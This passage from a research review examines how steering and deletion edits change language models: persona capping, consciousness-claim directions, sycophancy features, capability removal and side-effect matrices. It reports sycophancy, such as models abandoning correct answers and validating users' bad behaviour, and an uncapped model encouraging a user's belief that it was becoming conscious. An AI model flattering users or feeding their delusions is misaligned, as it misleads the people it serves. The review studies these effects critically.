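The edit raises the reading h·a to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, the best setting cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose that setting from many, partly because it did well on those same tests, so the result is probably slightly inflated. They did not run these tests on models steered away from the assistant, for which they report only that text quality fell at high strengths.

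Capping also changed what Qwen said about its own mind in one long conversation. A simulated user insisted that the model was becoming conscious, and the uncapped model eventually replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, the model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and stopped encouraging the user's delusions.

### Claims to have a mind and theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In people, it includes recognising one's own mental states. Training a model to deny that it has a mind could therefore make it worse at understanding the minds of its users.

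In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with versions of the same models in which they had counteracted the effects of safety training. On a scale from 0 to 10, the altered models rated themselves higher for consciousness (by 2.1 points), sentience (1.8), agency (2.9), personhood (1.2) and having a soul (2.4). Their scores on three tests of theory of mind did not change significantly.

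In July, the same team published a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the comparison and added a more targeted edit. They steered with a difference-in-means direction built from examples in which a model affirmed that it was conscious and examples in which it denied this. This "consciousness direction" changes what a model claims about itself, but its existence is not evidence that the model is conscious.

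The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. MoToMQA and HI-ToM are tests of theory of mind.

| Test | Safety training counteracted (March) | Safety training counteracted (July) | Consciousness direction added (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 (−5.0 to +9.7) | −1.4 (−6.0 to +3.2) | −4.3 (−11.4 to +2.8) |
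| HI-ToM | −4.2 (−9.1 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.8 to +2.1) | −6.8 (−10.1 to −3.5) |
| MMLU | +2.1 (−1.1 to +5.4) | 0.0 (−1.7 to +1.7) | −2.1 (−4.5 to +0.2) |

For the March results, but not the July ones, the models reasoned in writing before answering, which may explain some of the differences between the two sets of results.

Counteracting safety training had no significant effect on any of these tests in either study. In the July paper, adding the consciousness direction lowered HI-ToM accuracy from 40.5% to 33.7%. This drop is very unlikely to be chance, and it contradicts the paper's conclusion that theory of mind was unimpaired. The steered models lost some ability, though it may have been the ability to follow complicated stories, since HI-ToM uses stories in which characters move objects and tell one another where the objects are.

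### Why the null results are weak evidence of independence

A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with no change, but it may also be compatible with a large one. In the March study, Llama's score fell by 8.6 points on MoToMQA, which has only 70 questions on theory of mind. Given the standard error, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 4. Gemma-2-9B's loss of 8.0 points on HI-ToM was also not statistically significant.

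Researchers could argue for independence by deciding in advance on the largest loss they would accept, then checking whether the confidence interval excludes larger losses. With a limit of 3 points, the July results for counteracting safety training would pass on HI-ToM and MMLU but not on MoToMQA. These results are reasonably good evidence that this edit did little damage on average, and much better evidence than the March results.

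The MMLU result for the consciousness direction is less informative, because Kim and colleagues chose the steering strength partly by requiring MMLU accuracy to stay within 4 points of normal. Any loss was therefore almost certain to be small. They didn't use the theory-of-mind tests to choose the strength, and the significant loss appeared on one of those tests.

Both edits also increased models' claims to have a mind, whereas a developer would usually want to reduce them. If safety training had damaged theory of mind, counteracting that training afterwards might not restore the ability. According to the July paper, all the models the team first studied did become worse at theory of mind when their claims of consciousness were suppressed, but this changed as new models came out. Theory of mind may therefore be independent of claims of consciousness only in some models.

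Neither study found an edit that damaged theory of mind but left claims about the self intact, so the evidence shows at most a single dissociation.

### Beliefs that changed along with the claims

Although counteracting safety training largely spared theory of mind, it changed many related beliefs. Kim and colleagues asked the models to what extent various things have minds, emotions, intentions or free will. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 10 in the July study, with those of 500 US residents for comparison:

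| Rated for having a mind | Unedited models | Safety training counteracted | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Natural things, such as mountains and the wind | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
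| Humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | not asked |

Average belief in 13 supernatural items, such as ghosts, astrology and telepathy, also rose, from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3 when the researchers counteracted safety training, and to 2.11 when they added the consciousness direction. With the consciousness direction added, the average answer about vampires was that they probably exist. Belief in God rose from 4.58 on a six-point scale to 4.81 and 5.01 with the same two interventions, respectively.

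Editing what a model says about itself can therefore cause errors about vampires even when the model still passes a general knowledge test. This fits the geometric evidence, which suggests that an edit mainly disturbs whatever is related to its target. In Llama-3-8B, the consciousness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with a direction for attributing minds to other things, far higher than expected for unrelated directions.

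However, the beliefs may have changed because steering made the models more likely to say yes or give high ratings in general. The consciousness direction came from examples in which a model said yes or no to having experiences, so it could include this tendency. The ratings in the table support this explanation, since the steered models gave everything a score of about 7 and rated televisions and cars almost as highly as humans. A good check would be to ask the steered models about physical properties, such as how durable a robot is. Kim and colleagues used questions like that when they compared directions, but did not report how steering changed the answers.

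There is some evidence that the edits do more than push the models towards answering yes. On 95 questions from a large survey of American attitudes, both edits moved the models' answers closer to the public's. Some of the questions are gloomy statements to agree or disagree with, such as "I'm inclined to feel I'm a failure", so a model that agreed with everything would not match people's answers well. But the measure of closeness can also improve if steering just makes a model less certain, because people's answers vary widely.

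Alternatively, the edits may have moved the models away from their usual character. The mystical character that appeared when Lu and colleagues steered far from the assistant might well believe in ghosts and think that the wind has intentions, but an ordinary human character would not give a television a 7 for having a mind. Comparing the consciousness direction with the assistant axis would be an easy first test of this explanation, but neither team did so.

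### The user's "I" and the model's sense of being addressed

Pronouns also matter when the user says "I". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer believed by either the user ("I believe...") or a third person ("They believe..."). The first-person version raised sycophancy by 13.6% on average. The user's claimed expertise made little difference, so models deferred to a professor about as much as to a beginner.

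Changing "I" to "they" changes who holds the opinion as well as the grammar, and disagreeing with an absent professor doesn't contradict the user. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to whether the opinion belongs to the person they are talking to. It provides no evidence about the models' own use of "I".

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for the internal features behind such effects. They use *addressivity* to mean being directed at someone, which distinguishes a reply from a continuation of a text. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguished a conversation from a text to be continued, and a user's own opinion from a friend's. They also looked for features that responded to the *chat template*, the standard layout that separates the user's messages from the model's.

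The researchers then steered with one feature at a time, choosing the strongest effect that kept MMLU accuracy within 5% of normal on a small trial set. One of their tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user said, "I don't think that's right." These are the results for the chat versions of both models:

| Model | Feature added | Correct answers abandoned | MMLU accuracy |
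|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | User's own opinion | 76.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Someone else's opinion | 73.3% | 71.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Conversation | 85.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Text continuation | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 72.1% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | User's own opinion | 77.3% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Someone else's opinion | 68.7% | 58.9% |
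| Llama-3.1-8B | Conversation | 75.4% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text continuation | 67.0% | 60.6% |

The pronoun features had small effects on this test but larger ones on social questions. When people described their own bad behaviour and asked for a verdict, Gemma validated their feelings 50 points more often than human respondents did. Adding the feature for the user's own opinion increased this gap to 62 points, and adding the one for someone else's opinion reduced it to 39.

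Most of these edits reduced knowledge only slightly, and the ones that reduced sycophancy left instruction-following and conversational quality roughly unchanged. The exception was editing the conversation feature in Gemma, which had the largest effect on abandoned answers and lowered MMLU accuracy by 5 points. In Llama, the same feature responded to the user's own opinion and to the chat template, so that model does not represent the two cues entirely separately.

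Sun and colleagues report that random features had no comparable effect, but their results for Llama in debates are less clear. Random features at the same strength as the feature for the user's own opinion made Llama change sides 1.82 times per debate on average, up from 0.94. The real feature raised the number only from 1.44 to 1.63, on a larger set of debates. Some of the increase in sycophancy could therefore come from general disruption. None of the random features made Llama change sides less often, so the reductions in sycophancy are more convincing.

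Steering with addressivity features rarely had the intended effect on sycophancy in base models, even though these models could recognise who was being spoken to about as well as the chat models. This comparison is unfair because the base models were often steered less strongly. The researchers also steered both versions of each model with the same feature, taken from the base model. Agreement with users' wrong answers rose by 36 points in the chat version of Gemma and 2.5 points in its base version, while neither version of Llama changed by more than half a point. At least in Gemma, training as an assistant seems to have strengthened the connection between being addressed and agreeing. Different training might weaken this connection without making the model worse at recognising who is speaking to it.

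## Removal experiments: what is lost when a component is deleted

Steering can produce a behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, so researchers also delete components to test whether the behaviour depends on them. Deletion also helps show what a component does, because anything that gets worse afterwards probably depended on it. Steering shows this less reliably, since adding a large vector can damage capabilities that never used the direction.

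*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a removal test on a fitted direction that made a model's answers "derail" when added. Projecting the direction out reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 test questions and from 23 to 5 on another. Projecting out a random direction changed the wording of most answers, but 19 and 23 answers still derailed on the two sets. Most of the derailed answers, but not all, therefore depended on the fitted direction.

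A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret because the model may be able to produce the same behaviour in another way, as it apparently could when Jain and colleagues projected sycophancy directions out of a single layer. A deletion that breaks everything can be just as ambiguous.

### Deleting the weights for one language or for all

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, deleted weights from six multilingual models, two each from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They first trained each model further on English, Chinese and French literature separately. During this training they recorded each weight's gradient, which measures how much a small change to the weight would change the model's prediction error. The importance of a weight w for a language is

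importance = |w| × (sum of the sizes of its gradients over all training steps).

Setting a weight w to zero moves it by |w|, and the gradient measures how much the error changes per unit of movement. Multiplying |w| by the size of the gradient therefore gives a rough estimate of the harm from deleting the weight.

The researchers measured each weight's importance to the *shared core* by adding its scores for the three languages. They also looked for weights that ranked much higher for one language than for either of the others. For each of the four resulting rankings, one for the shared core and one for each language, they made a copy of the model and set the top 1% of weights in every layer and component to zero.

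They measured the damage from deleting the core with *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average negative log-probability a model gives the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the core raised perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 150,000, the approximate number of tokens in it. The damaged model did much worse than that because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

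This collapse is weaker evidence of a shared language system than it seems. Cui and colleagues chose the weights for their importance in all three languages, so deleting them was bound to harm all three. A weight that keeps the whole network stable would also score highly, even if it had no specific role in language. The researchers acknowledge that general damage could explain some of their results, and they suggest comparing deletions that harm overall performance equally but remove different weights.

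Deleting the weights for a single language caused milder, more selective harm. The activations for the three languages stayed in separate clusters, whereas deleting the core had pushed the clusters together. The researchers also used the models' activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to a story in their native language. Deleting the core reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60%, while deleting one language's weights mainly affected predictions for speakers of that language. Cui and colleagues give no perplexity figures for these smaller deletions, so their results don't directly show how much of each language the models lost.

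### Deleting features for a language or a grammatical concept

A more direct test is to delete the features tied to one language and measure how well the model then predicts text in every language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, using two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they found the two sparse-autoencoder features whose average activity in that language most exceeded their average activity in nine others. Projecting out these features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but affected the other languages far less. Wong and colleagues found the same pattern with features they chose by a different method.

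The exceptions make sense, because related languages can share features. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting French features hardly affected Japanese at any layer but noticeably harmed Spanish at some layers. At six layers, the second most French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. At some layers, deleting both French features at once harmed French more than the combined harm from deleting each one separately. This suggests that each feature can partly make up for the loss of the other, so deleting features one at a time may underestimate their importance.

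A model can predict French text badly and still know French. If it understands a French sentence but now expects the next word to be in English, it will give the correct French word a low probability. Srivastav's ablation of the language axis made a model fall back to English, which suggests that this can happen. Deleting language features may therefore remove the tendency to continue in French but leave much of the model's ability in French intact.

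Grammar is harder to separate by language. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. Up to half were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers deleted every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

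These figures measure how deleting features affects the probes, not the model's own grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues deleted the features from the activations given to the probes, so the probes could fail even if the model had other ways to form a plural. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on the probes did not have a similar effect on the model's writing.

Changing one feature at a time while Llama-3-8B translated sentences often changed the intended concept, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed the other concepts tested. The features for different concepts overlapped by only 14% on average, although masculine gender and singular number shared 41%, probably because many languages express both in one word, such as the French "il". A developer could therefore plausibly change tense without changing number, but would find it hard to change tense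 in German without also changing it in other languages.

### Removing capabilities one at a time

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove 24 capabilities from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one at a time. They added a small trained correction to the model's weight matrices. Each correction had a rank of 2, which means that it could respond to only two directions in a layer's input. The main part of the training objective was

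log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer),

which training pushed down so that the model would stop preferring the right answer. Another part penalised any effect of the correction on ordinary text. These are six of the results:

| Capability removed | Accuracy on it, before and after | Perplexity after (11.12 before) | Average score on all 24 capabilities after (49.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
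| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.05 | 51.3% |
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.11 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.21 | 48.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 37.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.18 | 42.6% |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 41.5% |

Translation and mathematics seem easy to remove alone, while removing language generation damages everything else. Perplexity stayed flat when translation or mathematics was removed partly because the training penalised changes to ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also measured perplexity on English encyclopaedia articles, which seldom require a model to translate or do sums. The average score on all 24 capabilities is a better test of side effects. On that measure, removing translation did little harm and removing common sense did the most, although removing common sense barely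 raised perplexity.

Language generation is unusual because perplexity measures almost the same thing as the capability. A model that can no longer choose a suitable next word has high perplexity by definition. But the average score also fell by 8 points, so the damage was not limited to perplexity.

It is less clear that the capabilities were gone. The tests were short, with at most 40 questions each, and the translation questions asked for single words, such as the French for "cat". In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than one wrong answer, so a model that knew nothing would score about 50%. If they scored these 24 tests the same way, 57.5% on translation is close to chance, but 0% on mathematics is far below it. A model can only be wrong every time if it can still tell right answers from wrong ones. The published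 formula does not prevent training from pushing the model past indifference to preferring the wrong answer, and this happened in some examples.

The side effects also depended heavily on the method. One task was to work out which of two named people receives an object from the other. SCALPEL reduced accuracy on this task by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. A method that located important layers by causal tracing and added noise to them reduced accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. Much of that increase in perplexity cannot have been necessary to remove the capability.

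### Attention heads that serve one task or many

The attention component of each layer consists of several *heads*, which work separately. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that a model needs for one task but not for others. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing them one at a time is slow. The researchers instead switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy after each deletion, and fitted the model

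accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of the deleted heads.

They assumed that most heads have no effect on a given task, so they could use *compressed sensing* to estimate which ones do from only 100 to 400 measurements.

Deleting the five most important heads for maths lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 41 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 60 points in Qwen-2.5-7B. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by only 1 point in each model. Deleting five other heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which were needed for swearing, lowered the swearing score by 80 points and the general average by half a point. Coding was less clearly separate. In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting five coding heads lowered a programming score by 35 points and the general average by nearly 4.

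The search also found a few *universal heads*, all in the first two layers, that several tasks depended on. Bair and colleagues excluded these from the results for single tasks, which makes the remaining heads look somewhat more specialised than an unfiltered search would. The table compares deletions in Llama-3.1-8B, with maths averaged over GSM8K and a test of plain arithmetic:

| Heads deleted | Change in maths (points) | Change in general tests (points) |
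|---|---|---|
| Five maths heads | −50.4 | −1.0 |
| Universal head 31 in layer 0 | −5.8 | −13.2 |
| Universal head 29 in layer 1 | −81.3 | −37.9 |

The first two rows show a double dissociation, because the maths heads mattered far more for maths, while head 31 in layer 0 mattered more for the general tests. This is some of the best evidence that a fairly deep capability can be damaged on its own.

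Deleting the maths heads may, however, remove something narrower than mathematical ability. Two of these heads accounted for most of the loss, and earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't retrieve the numbers will fail at maths even if its reasoning is intact. Bair and colleagues also found that a model performed poorly when they kept only the heads for a task and deleted most of the others, which suggests that those heads are necessary for the task but don't form a self-contained module for it.

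Tests of knowledge have a similar problem. In two smaller Llama models, deleting a single head reduced accuracy on MMLU to the 25% expected from guessing, but left the average of three other general tests unchanged. Bair and colleagues think such heads handle a question format rather than the knowledge itself. A fall in MMLU accuracy after an edit can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model has forgotten.

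### Damage that comes from the first token

Universal head 31 in layer 0 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Many models put much of their attention on the first token, which often has extremely large activations. Researchers call this token an *attention sink*, and its activations act as a fixed reference for the rest of the network. An edit that disturbs this token can therefore harm the whole model, whatever the edit was meant to remove.

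In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much of the loss caused by an ablation comes from this effect. The behaviour studied was *self-commitment*, in which a model's answer to one question shifts its answer to another. For example, whether a model says chess is physically demanding may depend on whether it has just answered yes or no to "Is chess a sport?"

Armstrong found a single direction for self-commitment in each model and ablated it at every token across a band of layers. Instead of setting the reading along the direction to zero, the edit set it to m, its average on ordinary text:

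h' = h − (h·u − m)u,

where u is the direction, with length 1. In all 19 instruction-tuned models, this removed at least 86% of the effect. It cost little in most of them, but perplexity rose by 81% in Qwen3-32B and to 15.4 times its normal value in Gemma-2-27B, which also lost 23 points on MMLU.

Armstrong then repeated the ablation but left the first token alone. It removed self-commitment about as well as before, and most of the cost disappeared:

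| Model | Perplexity relative to normal, every token edited | Perplexity relative to normal, first token spared | Separate answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.40 | 1.10 | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.86 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.81 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.44 | 1.01 | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.15 | 1.00 | 91% |
| Other 14 models | 1.00–1.08 | 1.00–1.01 | 78–99% |

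In Gemma-2-27B, the loss on MMLU also shrank from 23 points to 2. A reader who saw only the first version of the experiment could reasonably have concluded that self-commitment was deeply entangled with the model's knowledge. Using a weaker ablation or fewer layers either left more of the behaviour in place or still did a lot of damage.

Sparing the first token did not fix one side effect. The last column gives the proportion of questions, asked on their own, that the model still answered with the same yes or no. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, more than a third of the answers flipped. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. This is real entanglement, and perplexity did not detect it.

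The first token could also have contributed to the catastrophic effect that Cui and colleagues saw when they deleted a few shared-core weights, since some of those weights may help to maintain the attention sink. Nobody has tested this, and it would take a different experiment, because deleting a weight affects every token, not only the first.

### Training knowledge into removable parts

In all of these experiments, researchers looked for removable parts in a model that was already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to store certain knowledge in a removable part. They used *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

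The researchers added eight new experts to every such layer, copied from the existing experts that the model used more for text on the target subject than for general text. They then continued training, letting text on the target subject change only the new experts and the router. General text could change only the old experts and the router, and the model had to process it without the new experts. Extra penalties trained the router to send each kind of text to the right experts. Finally, a clean-up step suppressed the target knowledge that remained in the old experts.

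The main target was potentially hazardous knowledge of biology, which the researchers measured with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on this test by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%, and lowered the MMLU score by 2.9 points. The two versions were otherwise identical, so both drops were due entirely to removing the new experts.

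In a control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, the loss of accuracy depended on which experts were removed. Before the clean-up step, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on the biology test from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it to 78.9%. MMLU scores were almost the same after both deletions.

The separation was incomplete. Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% on the target test after the new experts were removed but before the clean-up, so much of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the model. The whole procedure also lowered its MMLU score by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%, compared with 2.9 points for removing the experts alone. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for between 57% and 75% of the fall in MMLU, although they make up only 15% of the questions. As in the geometric evidence, the unintended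 damage was mainly to knowledge related to the target.

Jin and colleagues repeated the procedure with knowledge of cybersecurity. Removing the new experts changed scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by about a point or less in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points. Developers can therefore train a model so that some of its knowledge is easier to remove, but the same method may not separate that knowledge from mathematical ability in every model.

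## Surveys of side effects across many behaviours

Researchers studying one behaviour can find only the side effects they choose to measure, and most choose the same few. Jin and colleagues found that removing cybersecurity knowledge made Gemma 4 worse at mathematics, but they would have missed this without a mathematics test. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included tests of fluency or general ability, but only two tested any behaviour closely related to the target. The geometric evidence suggests that steering should do most of its damage to these related behaviours.

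A survey reduces this problem by fixing a long list of behaviours in advance and measuring all of them whenever the researchers steer one.

### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues surveyed 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, including using analogies, writing secure code, calming angry customers and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they built a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a layer near the middle of the network. Some directions did not reliably change the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 steerable behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still measured the remaining behaviours, because a behaviour that can't be steered directly may still change as a side effect of steering another.

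The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in a row, the researchers took these steps:

1. They found the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which the model still wrote coherent text.
2. They chose five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four replies at each, for each of 96 prompts.
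3. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and each measured behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores s as the strength α increased. With ᾱ as the average strength, its slope is

 slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)².

5. They averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts to get one cell of the matrix.

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for one measured behaviour are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. The slope is 1.7/10 = 0.17. Multiplying by 4, the width of the range, gives a side effect of 0.68 points. This is the difference between steering fully against the steered behaviour and fully towards it, so steering in only one direction from zero would produce about half of it.

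A slope does not capture damage that is the same in both directions. If adding and subtracting a vector both make a model less clear, its clarity scores rise and then fall as steering goes from negative to positive, and the fitted line is flat. The matrix therefore leaves out much of the general disruption that steering causes, so its entries are better evidence of entanglement but may understate the total harm.

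Ong and colleagues counted a side effect only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the thousands of pairs they tested:

| Model | Pairs with a side effect | Side effects per steered behaviour | Median size (points) | Side effects above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33% | 22 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 32 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 33 | 0.25 | 22% |

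Side effects are therefore normal in these models, though most are modest. In a small check, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The pattern was also fairly stable. When the researchers rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

Behaviours can also interact when they are steered together. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a test of all 171 pairs of 19 personality traits in one model. It classes 64 pairs as constructive, 67 as dominant (one trait overrode the other) and 40 as destructive. All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model showed only when steered. The test used the maximum steering strength, so traits might clash less often under weaker steering.

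### One axis from terse to elaborate

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Behaviours such as taking initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages were at one end, and minimal answers and punchy advertising copy were at the other. Steering towards almost any behaviour also moved the model towards either longer explanations or more minimal answers, and the other scores changed accordingly.

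Ong and colleagues also estimated how many separate patterns each matrix contained. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns that singular value decomposition finds, the *participation ratio* is

(Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴,

which equals k when k patterns are equally strong. After rescaling the columns so that every measured behaviour counted equally, they got ratios between 4.6 and 4.9. Shuffled matrices gave 23 to 26. Hundreds of side effects therefore come from a handful of shared patterns.

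The main pattern still explained 71 to 76% of the variance after the researchers adjusted every score for length, so a tendency by the judge to score longer replies higher doesn't fully account for it. The scoring instructions alone don't account for it either, since the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance on unsteered replies.

Controlling how elaborate the replies are would not remove all the side effects. Without the main pattern, which runs from terse to elaborate replies, at least 80% of the significant effects kept their sign, and about half kept most of their size. Safety behaviours were mostly separate from this pattern in the Gemma models, but in Qwen strictness about refusing was closely tied to it, so making Qwen's answers shorter might also change what it refuses.

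These results fit poorly with the proposed hierarchy. How much a model elaborates changed along with nearly every other behaviour, even though it seems like a surface habit. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent, which sounds like a deeper ability, affected only nine.

### Effects with opposite signs

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In repeated random splits of the prompts, both effects kept their signs in both halves at least 95% of the time.

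A symmetric measure of similarity, such as cosine or subspace overlap, cannot predict both effects in these pairs, because it gives the same prediction for each and so gets at least one sign wrong. If the real effects are +0.4 and −0.2, the single prediction with the least squared error is their average, +0.1, which is off by 0.3 in both cases.

Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity and several variants predicted side effects. They fitted a line to all the behaviours but one, then used it to predict that behaviour's effects on the others and their effects on it. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best variant for each model explained 19 to 23%, but the researchers could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

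Opposite signs can't account for most of this failure, because they occurred in only 8 to 14% of the significant effects between steerable behaviours. Cosine also doesn't measure how sensitive each behaviour is, which matters a lot. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15%.

In all three models, the cosine between a steering direction and the model's refusal direction had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect of steering on refusal. Some developers assume that a new steering direction is safe if this cosine is low, but that check would need a moderate positive correlation, which the data rule out.

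### Forecasting side effects without steering

A better forecast has to treat the steered behaviour and the measured one differently. Ong and colleagues represented the steered behaviour by its steering direction, v, and the measured behaviour by a linear probe, r, which predicts the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fitted a linear map, W, which estimates the activations at the later layer from those at the layer where steering happens. The forecast is the dot product

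(Wv)·r.

The map estimates how the edit changes activations later in the network, and the probe uses that estimate to predict the effect on the other behaviour. Training W and the probes used between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for a full matrix.

Under this rule, steering two behaviours can affect each other with opposite signs. For example, suppose behaviour A has the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), while B has the direction (0, 1) and the probe (0.4, 1). If W is the identity, steering A changes B by 0.4, and steering B changes A by −0.5. The two steering directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity would predict no effect either way.

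The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to fit the method. Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58% of the time.

The advantage over cosine is much smaller than the theory might suggest. On the same test, cosine correctly predicted 66%, 75% and 67% of directions, and the differences could be due to chance. Cosine can do this well because most pairs don't have opposite signs. The new method was clearly better at ranking all the side effects of a newly steered behaviour, with average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. It also works for behaviours that have no usable steering direction.

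Neither method finds the largest side effects well. A list of the behaviours that had changed most when researchers steered other things did better. In Gemma-3-4B, 54% of the top five behaviours on the list were among the largest effects, compared with 25% of the top five forecasts. A developer could reasonably use the list to decide what to test and the forecast to guess whether each behaviour will increase or decrease.

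### Safety behaviours and the choice of method

Ong and colleagues steered every behaviour with the same kind of vector, so their matrices can't separate the side effects of a behaviour from those of the method. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their benchmark, which first appeared in September 2025 with seven categories of behaviour and 17 datasets, now has nine categories and 18 datasets. The researchers suppressed refusal, reduced two kinds of hallucination and reduced two kinds of social bias, then measured everything else. Their score for side effects was

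entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²),

taken over the datasets outside the target category. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, so an accidental improvement also counts as entanglement. It also gives extra weight to large changes. Two changes of 10 points give a score of 10, while one of 20 and one of zero give about 14.

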